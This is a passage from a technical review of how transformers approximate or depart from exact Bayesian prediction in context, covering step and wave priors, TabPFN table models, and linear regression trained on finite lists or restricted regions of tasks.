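Müller and colleagues present the sloped waves as something earlier researchers had thought impossible. They cite *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), in which Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from several families of functions. When a new function belonged to one of those families, a network trained on a mixture of families did nearly as well as one trained on that family alone, even though it also had to identify the family.

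Combinations of function families were harder to predict. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one network on lines and cosine waves, then gave it examples from weighted sums of the two. It predicted reasonably well when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, but erratically when both contributed substantially.

A difference in noise helps reconcile the two results. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on data without noise. Their lines passed through the origin, so one example fixes a line's slope and a second example from a combined curve rules the line out. A cosine with unknown height and frequency normally fails to fit by the third example. Every function in the prior then has zero likelihood, so there is no exact posterior for the network to approximate. In the experiment of Müller and colleagues, the waves are only twice as high as the standard deviation of the noise, so a few examples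 from a slightly sloped wave are compatible with both families.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Yadlowsky and colleagues mention getting similar results when they added some to their data. But if the noise is small, a substantial combination of a line and a wave is still extremely improbable under the prior, and the network will have seen little like it in training. They also found a similar breakdown within a single family of functions. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training examples would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions were good for moderately rare frequencies but much worse for extremely rare ones.

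In another experiment, a network did combine two families where exact Bayesian inference would not. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained it on linear functions of 20 inputs with either two or 20 nonzero coefficients. They then gave it 16 examples from functions with intermediate numbers of nonzero coefficients. With about four, its predictions fell between those of networks trained on each family separately. Without noise, 16 examples would rule out every function with two nonzero coefficients, so exact Bayesian prediction would use only the family with 20.

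### A perfect average that the posterior rejects

A posterior can't always fit a curve that some average of its latents can represent, although the sloped waves might suggest otherwise. Müller and colleagues show this by extending the step prior to include steps down as well as up. Averaging a step up and a step down can produce a curve that rises and then falls, but the posterior average isn't the one that fits best.

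Suppose the true curve is 0 on the left third of the range, 0.5 on the middle third and 0 on the right third. One step in the prior goes from −0.5 to 0.5 at the first boundary, and another goes from 0.5 to −0.5 at the second. Their average matches the true curve exactly.

| Curve | Left | Middle | Right | Mean squared error | Excess log loss (nats per example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large step up | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 8.3 |
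| Large step down | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.167 | 8.3 |
| Average of the two large steps | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Small step up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 2.1 |
| Small step down | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 | 2.1 |
| Average of the two small steps | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 1.3 |

Each large step is wrong by 0.5 on two thirds of the examples, so it loses ⅔ × 12.5 = 8.3 nats per example. The best single step has a height of 0.25, is wrong by 0.25 on two thirds of the examples, and loses 2.1 nats per example. (The prior's values are spaced 0.02 apart, so its closest steps have heights of 0.24 and 0.26, which hardly changes the result.) The difference is about 6.25 nats per example, so after 30 examples each large step is about 10⁸¹ times less probable than a small one.

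Two small steps fit equally well, one up at the first boundary and one down at the second. If the data favour neither, the posterior mean is 0.125, then 0.25, then 0.125. This matches the paper's plot, where the exact forecast is much flatter than the data. Müller and colleagues point out that more examples would not help, because they would also be evidence against each of the large steps.

With noisy data, the forecast is usually less symmetrical than this, because chance errors on the left and right make one small step fit better than the other. Chance runs of heads or tails favoured one of two equally wrong coins in the same way. With 30 evenly spaced examples, the exact learner would be more than 99% sure of one of the small steps in about two thirds of datasets, and would then predict roughly 0, 0.25, 0.25 or the reverse.

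A mixture of two biased coins can have exactly the same distribution as a fair coin, but an average of two curves matches only the mean. On the left, an equal mixture of the two large steps predicts a value near −0.5 or 0.5, but the true value is near 0, five standard deviations from both. The mixture loses 6.1 nats per example, far more than a mixture of the small steps. A learner that scored whole mixtures by log loss would also reject the large steps, while one that scored the average curve by squared error would choose them. Adding curves with two jumps to the prior would solve the problem under either score.

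### When the network departs from the posterior

In most of these experiments, the network's forecasts were close to the exact Bayesian ones. The exceptions show which errors come from the network rather than the posterior.

One exception occurs when the examples are very improbable under the prior. With the prior of steps up and down, Müller and colleagues moved groups of points further and further apart. The exact posterior remained well defined, because normally distributed noise gives every dataset positive density. The network's predictions followed it at first, but then began copying the values of the nearest examples.

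The amount of training explains why. Thirty examples from the three-part curve have a density about 10²⁷ times lower under the best single step than under the true curve. The largest training runs covered about 26 million datasets, so the network almost certainly never saw anything similar, and the training loss could not correct its output for such data, even though Bayes' rule still defines a prediction.

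Another exception comes from the architecture. Müller and colleagues trained a network to forecast tosses of coins whose biases ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, then gave it examples that were all heads. The exact Bayesian probability of another head is 0.66 after one head and 0.91 after ten. The network's forecast stayed the same regardless of the number of heads.

The reason is that a transformer combines information through attention, which computes weighted averages with weights that sum to one. If every example has the same internal representation v, the result is

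a₁v + a₂v + … + aₙv = v,

so ten heads produce the same signal as one. This transformer had no information about position from which it could have recovered the number. More training cannot fix the problem, because no setting of the weights lets the network count identical examples.

In a third case, the network's error improved its prediction. When many examples came from a sloped wave, the exact posterior no longer predicted the slope, but the network still predicted a sloped wave. The number of examples was within its training range, so an unfamiliar dataset size can't explain this. The eight best networks made similar errors on sloped waves, and all exaggerated the wave's height compared with the exact forecast. Müller and colleagues suggest that the architecture favours such predictions. The training objective didn't reward this tendency, which happened to suit the data here.

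Networks may not always share a tendency, however. The 100 networks in the first section made different predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, but they were ordinary three-layer networks, not transformers, so their differences do not show how much transformers vary.

### How close the match can be

Agarwal and colleagues, whose experiment with random pairings of symbols is described in the first section, found that transformers matched exact Bayesian prediction similarly closely on other tasks. In one, a hidden state moved at random among five values and produced a visible symbol at each step. On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, the uncertainty in the transformer's forecasts, measured as entropy, differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 symbols, the difference was 0.029 bits, which is much larger but still small.

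The transformer matched exact Bayesian prediction less closely on linear regression with three inputs and six noisy examples. Its forecasts had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact posterior predictive, compared with less than 0.001 nats for the random pairings. A network of similar size without attention had a divergence of 0.22 nats.

These results are compatible with the failures Müller and colleagues found. Agarwal and colleagues drew their test problems from the training distributions, apart from the longer sequences, and gave their transformers positional information. Müller and colleagues looked for datasets that training would almost never produce, and for a task their architecture could not represent.

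One of Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments also shows that a close match in training does not guarantee a close match outside it. They trained a second transformer with attention disabled in its top two layers. Its average error was 0.0016 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, but 1.79 bits on sequences of 50, more than 60 times the full transformer's error.

In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from forecasts to latents. They trained transformers to output samples from the posterior of several common statistical models. On real datasets, the samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler used in the image experiments.

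### Networks that predict from tables

The best-known prior-data fitted networks are the TabPFN models, which predict one column of a table from the others, using the rows with known answers as examples. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, says the company trained its model only on synthetic tables. The first TabPFN handled a thousand rows of clean numbers, and this version handles a million rows. Its successor, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranked first on seven benchmarks in September 2026.

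These models' priors are programs that generate tables from random networks of causes and effects. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior under these priors to compare with the models' forecasts, so it is harder to tell whether a bad forecast comes from the prior or the neural network.

TabPFN-v2 can predict poorly when the answer lies outside the range of its examples. In *From Tables to Time*, Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) used it to forecast time series by treating each date as a row. They gave it 800 points of an artificial series and had it forecast the next 200. It continued seasonal patterns very well, but its forecasts for rising trends stayed near the range of the values it had seen.

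The difference depends partly on how the table represents time. Hoo and colleagues describe each date by its position in the day, week and year. Next January therefore has almost the same calendar values as last January, so the model can copy the earlier pattern, but a rising trend has no earlier equivalent to copy.

Hoo and colleagues attribute the failure to how TabPFN-v2 was trained. Training splits the rows of each synthetic table at random into examples and queries, so most queries have answers within the range of the examples. Such a split would rarely resemble this forecasting test. If rows are spread evenly along a line, the chance that 800 random examples all fall in the first 80% of it is 0.8⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸. A prior can therefore contain many straight lines even though training hardly ever requires the network to extend one this far.

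In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a later version on exact calculations. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into programs, used each program to fill a table, and gave the models about 100 rows as examples. The queries were random rows in one test and the rows with the largest answers in the other. Nearly all of those largest answers exceeded every answer in the examples.

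| Method | Correct answers, random rows | Correct answers, largest rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% |
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% |

PySR, a program that searches for a formula to fit the data, correctly answered every query with a large answer in 72 of the 100 tables, so the rows usually contained enough information to find the rule. TabPFN v2.5 answered all of these queries correctly in two tables. Giving it 16 times as many rows raised its accuracy to 62.0% on random rows but only to 8.2% on the largest rows.

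Cheng and colleagues conclude that the problem is the model's built-in assumptions, not a lack of information. A preference for formulas is also a kind of prior, which suits data that come from formulas. Their measure is also strict, because a prediction counts as correct only if it rounds to the right whole number. On the largest rows, the predictions of TabPFN v2.5 typically explained 76% of the variation in the answers, so it did follow trends beyond its examples. TabPFN v2 typically did worse than always predicting the average answer, which is consistent with what Hoo and colleagues found.

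### Tables from a different population

Another common problem is a change in the population the data come from. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including four versions of TabPFN, on real data about loans, voting and lead levels in children's blood. In the voting data, the queries came from the South of the United States and the examples came from other parts of the country.

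When the population changed, the models became less likely to rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The reported falls in this probability ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. The largest were on the blood data, where the two populations differed in household poverty. Models that did better on the original population also tended to do better on the new one.

The new populations may be harder to predict, so these falls do not show how much of the error was avoidable. Loza and colleagues also conclude that training on real data does not make models more robust than training on synthetic data, but they count all the TabPFN versions as trained on real data. That classification contradicts what Prior Labs reports for TabPFN-3 and Hoo and colleagues report for TabPFN-v2, so the comparison is unreliable.

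Other evidence is more favourable. *TabPFN* (2025), an analysis of the model for statisticians, found that without any adjustment it can sometimes beat specialised methods for prediction under covariate shift. TabPFN-3.5 had mixed results on benchmark tests that require predictions about a hospital or country absent from the examples, or about a later period. For tables of all sizes combined, conventional neural networks tuned to each dataset had the highest scores, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of its competitors on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

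Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* describes versions of TabPFN-3 for out-of-distribution data. They have the same weights as the standard versions and differ only in how the software rescales the table before the network processes it.

Another approach is to change the training data, as Müller and colleagues recommend for inputs unlike any the network was trained on. In *Mitra-v2*, Kong (2026) credits a wider mix of synthetic data with helping Amazon's table model adapt to new tables. Prior Labs similarly adjusted the prior of TabPFN-3.5 towards grouped data, such as patients from several hospitals. But the company also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell, so the benchmark results can't show how much of the improvement came from the prior.

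## Linear regression after training on a finite list of tasks

The exact posterior for linear regression takes only a few lines of algebra to calculate, unlike the posteriors for TabPFN's priors. A trained transformer can also predict new linear regression tasks much better than the exact posterior for its own training distribution. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed list of regression tasks and tested them on tasks not on the list.

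Each task is a vector w of eight numbers. An example consists of an input x, which is eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an output y, which is w·x plus noise with variance 0.25. A sequence holds up to 16 examples from one task, and the network predicts each output from its input and the earlier examples. Before training, the researchers drew a list of M vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used a vector picked at random from this list, with fresh inputs and noise. The test vectors were new draws from the same normal distribution.

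The network outputs a single number and is trained to minimise squared error. The ideal output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, by an argument like the one for log loss in the first section.

### Two priors and two exact predictions

For a new input x, the exact prediction is ŵ·x, where ŵ is the posterior mean of w. As with the lists of curves in the previous section, each vector's weight depends on its own squared errors. With a noise variance σ² of 0.25 and equal prior probabilities for the M listed vectors, Bayes' rule gives

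ŵ = Σₘ wₘ exp(−2 Σᵢ(yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)²) / Σₘ exp(−2 Σᵢ(yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)²).

This is the prediction of the list posterior. An ideal in-context learner trained on the list would output it for every sequence.

The other prior is the normal distribution from which the researchers drew the list. Its density is proportional to exp(−|w|²/2), so the posterior density is proportional to

exp(−½ [|y − Xw|²/σ² + |w|²]),

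where the rows of X are the inputs and y is the list of outputs. The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is normal and its mean is also its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives Xᵀ(y − Xw)/σ² = w, and hence

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

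A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two predictions can be. Suppose the list is {−1, 1} and the true value of w is 0.2. The list posterior has mean tanh(4Σxᵢyᵢ), and ridge regression estimates w as Σxᵢyᵢ/(Σxᵢ² + 0.25). The table assumes that every input is 1 or −1 and that the noise cancels out, so that Σxᵢyᵢ is 0.2 times the number of examples.

| Examples seen | Estimate of w, list {−1, 1} | Estimate of w, Gaussian prior |
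|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.197 |

The list learner settles on 1, the closer of its two options, just as the learner in the coin example settled on the 0.6 coin. Its squared error rises from 0.04 before any data to 0.64. With real noise, it would favour −1 after 16 examples in about 5% of datasets, and its error would then be even larger.

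Adding vectors to the list helps only slowly when they have eight dimensions. A typical new vector has a length of about 2.8. The nearest of 64 listed vectors is usually about 2 units away from it, and the nearest of 32,768 is still about 0.9 away. Halving that distance would take roughly 256 times as many vectors. A learner that settles on a vector 0.9 away has an average squared error of about 0.8, excluding output noise, whereas ridge regression has an error of about 0.3 after 15 examples.

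### What the transformers learned

The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. When the training list had up to about 64 tasks, the network's errors closely matched those of the list posterior. It predicted almost optimally on listed tasks but poorly on new ones.

As the list grew, the network's error on new tasks fell much faster than the list posterior's. Past a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the network came close to ridge regression on new tasks, while the list posterior was still clearly worse. On the listed tasks, the network did worse than the list posterior, so it had not minimised its training loss.

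Memorising the list would still have improved predictions on the training tasks at this point. By the bound in the first section, the total log loss of an exact learner that knows a list of 32,768 vectors exceeds that of a learner told the right vector by at most ln 32,768, or 10.4 nats. For a learner with the Gaussian prior, the average excess over 16 examples is about 15 nats. Although the network was trained on squared error rather than log loss, these figures show that the list still contained a lot of useful information about the training tasks.

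Raventós and colleagues also tested the networks on vectors midway between two listed ones, rescaled to a typical length. With 32 tasks on the list, the networks' error matched the list posterior's. With 1,024 tasks, it was lower than the list posterior's but higher than ridge regression's, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression's.

One possible explanation is that the transformer stores a long list of tasks only approximately. To test this, the researchers replaced each listed vector in the prior with a small normal distribution centred on it, choosing the width that gave the best predictions on new tasks. The exact posterior for this blurred list did better than the original list posterior, but with 2¹³ or more tasks the transformer did better still.

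Nor do the networks simply prefer ridge regression whatever the data. When the researchers drew the listed vectors from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. Beyond it, more training brought the networks closer to the best predictions for new Laplace tasks. (The researchers estimated these by training a network on an endless supply of such tasks.)

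The threshold rose with the dimension of the tasks, from about 2¹⁴ in eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. With about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the list posterior moved further from it as the dimension grew. One would expect the list posterior to do so if the exact learner needs listed vectors near every possible new one.

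### Longer training, larger networks and weight decay

Raventós and colleagues found that seeing each listed task more often can make a network memorise the list more or less thoroughly, depending on the list's length. When they doubled or quadrupled the number of training sequences, networks with lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks became less like ridge regression, but networks with longer lists became more like it. The threshold is the list length at which the effect of extra training reverses. It was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps.

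A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training it for four times as many steps did not change the threshold. With shorter lists, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved back towards the list posterior. For a list of M tasks, the time to this turning point was roughly proportional to M^0.47, so making the list four times as long about doubled the time. Above about 1,000 tasks, the network instead kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks were not merely undertrained, though they acknowledge that training was finite and that the learning rate fell to zero.

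Adding layers to the small network or widening it raised the threshold, but widening the eight-layer network had no effect. Extra capacity therefore seems to promote memorisation, up to a point. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold, but networks past the threshold then matched ridge regression less closely.

### A failure of optimisation that helps on new tasks

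Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian" and conclude that Bayesian inference on the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain it. Their conclusion concerns what the network learned and does not contradict Bayes' rule. The list posterior is still the best possible predictor for tasks drawn from the list, and it had the lower loss on those tasks in the experiments. Past the threshold, the network did not learn this optimal predictor, which helped it on new tasks because the list prior gives them zero probability.

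Ridge regression is also exact Bayesian inference, under the Gaussian prior. A statistician who suspected that new tasks might come from outside the list could get the same benefit by giving some prior probability to other vectors, just as the learner in the coin example could have done for a fair coin.

Another experiment suggests why the failure leads to ridge regression rather than to another flawed predictor. The researchers averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite list of tasks and one trained on an endless supply, then measured the resulting network's loss on the finite list. Averaging hardly increased the loss for lists of about 2¹³ tasks or more, but increased it a great deal for shorter lists. Training on a long list therefore seems to lead to nearly the same solution as training on unlimited tasks, even though a solution with a lower training loss exists.

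Transformers do not generally avoid the errors of exact inference in this way. Feder and Urbanke drew new source parameters for every training sequence, so there was no finite list to memorise. In one test, the symbols came from two independent chains, and both chains switched to new transition rules after 256 symbols. The exact Bayesian predictor assumed that the rules never change. In theory, this predictor's extra loss at the 1,024th symbol was 0.345 bits per symbol, and the transformer's was nearly the same, at 0.350 bits.

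### Memorising against generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an account of when a network will depart from the list posterior. They apply Bayes' rule a second time, to training itself. In their model, training compares a memorising predictor, which for regression is the list posterior, with a generalising predictor, which is ridge regression. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

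η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

Here ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities, in bits, of the memorising and generalising predictors.

The first term represents the evidence from training. An ideal Bayesian learner would add an average of ΔL to the log odds for each training sequence, so its evidence would grow in proportion to N. Networks learn more slowly, and their loss typically falls as a power of training time. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore let the evidence grow as N^(1−α), with a coefficient γ that sets the scale.

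The other term comes from a prior that favours simple predictors, giving each a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). The exact complexity K is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. K cannot be computed in general, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

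The model's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors:

σ(η) × memorising forecast + [1 − σ(η)] × generalising forecast,

where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) is the probability that corresponds to the log odds.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this model on linear regression and two other problems, estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn and classifying noisy items. The experiments formed 72 grids, each with 11 list lengths and many stages of training. For each grid, they fitted the constants α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of list length and training stage, and held back the rest for testing. On regression, the model's forecasts explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions (R² = 0.97). The fitted probability σ(η) also correlated at 0.99 with a measure of how much closer a network was to one predictor than to the other.

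### Why generalisation can fade

The formula explains why a network may generalise well early in training and then lose the ability. At first there is little evidence, so the complexity term dominates and the model favours ridge regression. The list posterior has a lower training loss, however, so the evidence for it keeps accumulating and eventually outweighs its complexity. The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which happens after

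N\* = [ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

training steps. A longer list makes the memorising predictor more complex and also reduces its advantage in loss, because the list covers the space of tasks more densely. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, for example, and doubling the list doubled the complexity term and halved ΔL, the switch would take 16 times as long.

The model also fits the effect of network size. Wider networks memorised more and had smaller fitted values of β, which means a smaller penalty for complexity. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that the threshold rose when they enlarged their small network.

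A good fit with three adjustable constants does not show that training performs Bayesian updating. The complexity measure depends on compressed Python code, and a predictor that is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to implement. In three classification experiments, the researchers had to multiply the code size of the generalising predictor by five to get a good fit. They also fitted the model only to sequences from listed tasks, not from new ones. Networks trained with a constant learning rate often stopped short of full memorisation, which the formula does not predict. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but the result depended on details. In one regression experiment, this worked with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

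*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. In this theory, the evidence for the more accurate solution grows in proportion to the number of observations n, while the penalty for its complexity grows only as log n. The posterior therefore favours a simple, less accurate solution when n is small and shifts to a complex, more accurate one as n grows.

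Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on nearly the same regression problem. With 16 to 128 tasks on the list, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression during training and then rose towards that of the list posterior. To measure complexity, they estimated how quickly the loss increased when they slightly changed the trained weights. Memorising networks were simpler than ridge-like networks for short lists and more complex for longer ones. The switch came at about the list length where generalisation began to fade. But the measured complexity stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which they had not expected. They suggest that the networks may have memorised the longer lists incompletely.

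### Does memorisation always win in the end?

Both formulas imply that the threshold depends on how long the model is trained. For any finite list, the memorising predictor has some advantage on the training tasks, so the evidence for it grows without limit as training continues. Raventós and colleagues instead expect a sharp transition at a fixed list length, even with unlimited training sequences for each task.

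Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the evidence from Raventós and colleagues, who found that the network's distance from ridge regression kept shrinking past the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues ran their own regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks and found that the network was approaching both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but the memorising predictor faster. They think such networks would probably move away from ridge regression eventually, but these experiments ended after 100,000 steps without showing this.

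They did observe the switch on the urn problem when they trained for much longer, up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. Both switches came later than the formula predicted. Under the formula, generalisation can also last indefinitely in practice, because N\* becomes enormous when the two predictors give almost the same forecasts.

Some evidence favours a real limit. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 362 or more tasks approached ridge regression and stayed there, although their theory predicts that the networks should eventually have moved away from it. They leave the reason open, listing limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training as possibilities. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied tasks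 in which each symbol depends on the one before. With more than about 256 tasks, the networks memorised only some of them, and extrapolating the trend suggests that they would memorise none above about 5,000. A second estimate, based on how quickly the memorisation time grows, was consistent with this figure. Both estimates are extrapolations, so they cannot rule out very slow memorisation.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows the same split in a simpler model whose training can be analysed mathematically. The training loss always falls, but the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

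### Reading out the prior

Most of these studies identify what a network has learned by comparing its predictions with those of the two exact learners. A match does not establish which prior the network has learned, because different priors can give the same prediction. In the one-dimensional example, the list {−1, 1} and the standard normal prior both have mean zero, so both give a prediction of zero for every input before the first example.

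*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example in which two different priors still lead to the same average predictions after an observation. The task has two coefficients, and the observation has input (1, 1) and output 1. One prior is Gaussian and the other is a "spike-and-slab" prior, which favours coefficients very close to zero. Both posteriors have a mean of 0.5 for each coefficient. The Gaussian posterior has a single peak at that mean, but under the spike-and-slab posterior one coefficient is probably near 1 and the other near 0. For the input (1, −1), both posteriors predict an average output of zero, but the Gaussian forecast has one peak and the spike-and-slab forecast has two.

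Their alternative, predictive Monte Carlo, samples from the network's implied prior or posterior by using the network to generate data. For regression, the procedure starts with a prompt of examples or with no examples. It draws a random input, samples an output from the network's forecast, adds the pair to the context and repeats this 56 times. An ordinary least-squares fit to the completed sequence then gives one sample of w. An exact list learner would settle on a single listed vector in each long run, and across many runs each vector would appear in proportion to its posterior probability. Under the Gaussian prior, the fitted vectors would spread over a continuous range.

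The method needs a full forecast distribution, but the networks of Raventós and colleagues output only a single number. Aswadi and colleagues therefore trained new two-layer transformers that divide the range of outputs into 256 bins and assign a probability to each. They trained one network for each list length that is a power of two from 1 to 65,536.

With eight tasks on the list, the samples drawn without a prompt matched the training list and clearly differed from the Gaussian prior. After eight examples from a listed task, they closely matched the list posterior. With longer lists, the sampled posteriors moved from the list posterior towards the Gaussian one. With 32 tasks, the network approached the Gaussian posterior early in training and later moved towards the list posterior. The shift between the two kinds of learner and the decline in generalisation are therefore visible in the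 inferred latents as well as in the predictions. On the urn problem, the samples shifted as the list grew, but this was not apparent from the predictions at the prompt length tested.

The method becomes less informative for very long lists, because a long enough list resembles the Gaussian distribution that produced it. For the network trained on eight regression tasks, the samples matched neither the list posterior nor the Gaussian one when the prompt came from a new task. The network may behave like neither learner on such prompts. Alternatively, the samples may not represent a posterior, because the method requires the network's forecasts to settle down in a consistent way as it generates more data. Exact Bayesian forecasts do this, but a trained network's may not, and Aswadi and colleagues know of no practical test to distinguish between these explanations.

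## Linear regression after training on one region of tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew new tasks from the same normal distribution as the listed ones, so a longer list brought the training tasks closer to the new ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on regression vectors from one region of the task space and tested them on vectors from the rest of it. Increasing the number of training vectors did not add any from outside the training region.

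Each vector w has ten numbers and a length of one, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers fixed one direction, the pole, and drew training vectors uniformly from those within an angle φ of it. Each training sequence used a new vector and 50 examples, with standard normal inputs x and outputs w·x, either exact or with noise of variance 0.25. Each comparison included twelve networks, trained on regions ranging from φ = 15° to φ = 180°, the whole sphere. The test vectors came from bands five degrees wide, at an angle δ from the pole. If δ is greater than φ, the test vector has zero density under the prior.

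### How well the exact posterior can do

Suppose the outputs are noisy, with variance σ², and the true vector w\* lies outside the region. The inputs vary equally in every direction, so each example lowers the log probability of a permitted vector w, relative to w\*, by an average of

|w − w\*|² / (2σ²).

As in the coin example, the posterior concentrates on the permitted latent closest to the truth. Here that is the vector on the region's edge at an angle of δ − φ from w\*. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2cos θ, which is also the expected squared error from predicting with one when the other is true, leaving out the noise. With many examples, the error of the exact posterior therefore tends to

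2 − 2cos(δ − φ).

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, because w\* has length one. Exact inference eventually does worse whenever the nearest permitted vector is more than 60° from w\*.

The posterior mean must lie in the convex hull of the training region, because it is an average of vectors in that region. For a true vector at 175°, the closest point in the hull has a squared error of (cos φ − cos δ)², so no posterior mean can do better, whatever the data. Goddard and colleagues write that the mean must lie in the region itself, which is not quite right because an average of unit vectors is usually shorter than one. Under a uniform prior on the whole sphere, for example, the posterior mean before any data is zero.

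| Training angle φ | Share of the sphere covered | Limit of the exact posterior's error at 175° | Lowest error of any posterior mean at 175° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.00007% | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.29 | 2.90 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The difference between the last two columns matters for a prompt of 50 examples. When φ is 120°, every vector on the region's edge is between 55° and 65° from the true vector, so it takes many examples to identify the nearest one. Until then, the posterior is spread around the edge, and its mean can have a smaller error than any single permitted vector.

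Without noise, no exact posterior exists for comparison, because ten examples determine w\* and rule out every permitted vector. The limit still describes a learner that assumes very little noise and sees many examples.

### Networks that solve tasks over the whole sphere

Without noise, the transformers trained on regions smaller than about 120° predicted well only inside their region. Those trained on larger regions had low and roughly equal errors at every angle. With noise, this shift occurred at about 135°. Networks trained on regions of 45° or more already showed some ability to predict outside those regions.

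The threshold was about 120° whether the network had two, three or ten layers, and it stayed there when the researchers changed the number of dimensions. A region of 120° covers 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, so the result does not depend on high-dimensional regions covering nearly the whole sphere. Yes-or-no classification had a similar transition at about 135°. When the latent was the 12 parameters of a small nonlinear network, the transition was at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters.

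Networks trained on unit vectors from regions of about 45° or more also predicted accurately for shorter vectors in the same directions. An exact Bayesian learner would not, because its prior gives zero probability to any length other than one. If the true vector has length 0.5 and a permitted direction, the posterior converges on the unit vector in that direction, and the squared error is 0.25, the same as from always predicting zero.

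Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks on finite lists of 4 to 2,048 task vectors, which let them vary the size of the region and the number of tasks separately. Networks with too few tasks did badly on new vectors even inside the region, consistent with the memorisation that Raventós and colleagues found with short lists. Networks with more tasks but a small region did well only inside it, while those with many tasks and a large region did well everywhere. The number of tasks a network needed to do well everywhere depended on how widely the tasks were spread.

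For tasks near the opposite pole, "well" meant a squared error below 0.04. A network that met this standard after training on a region of 120° or 135° had a lower error than any posterior mean could achieve under its training prior, even by the more generous bound in the table.

### Why a network might ignore the edge of its region

One possible reason is that training barely rewards a network for learning where the training region ends. An exact learner whose prior covers the whole sphere has a total log loss at most ln(1/s) higher than one whose prior covers only the region, where s is the region's share of the sphere. This follows from the reasoning behind the first section's bound on total log loss. In ten dimensions, the maximum difference is 14 nats for a region of 15°, but only 0.06 nats for a region of 120°. The networks minimised squared error rather than log loss, but for the larger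 region, learning to exclude the remaining 6% of the sphere would still have reduced the training loss very little.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the same angle gives a limit of 0.29 nats, nearly five times as much, yet the threshold hardly moved.

Another explanation is that the network's architecture makes it treat combinations of training tasks as tasks too. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved a result of this kind for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention whose prediction is

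x · A[(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ)/m].

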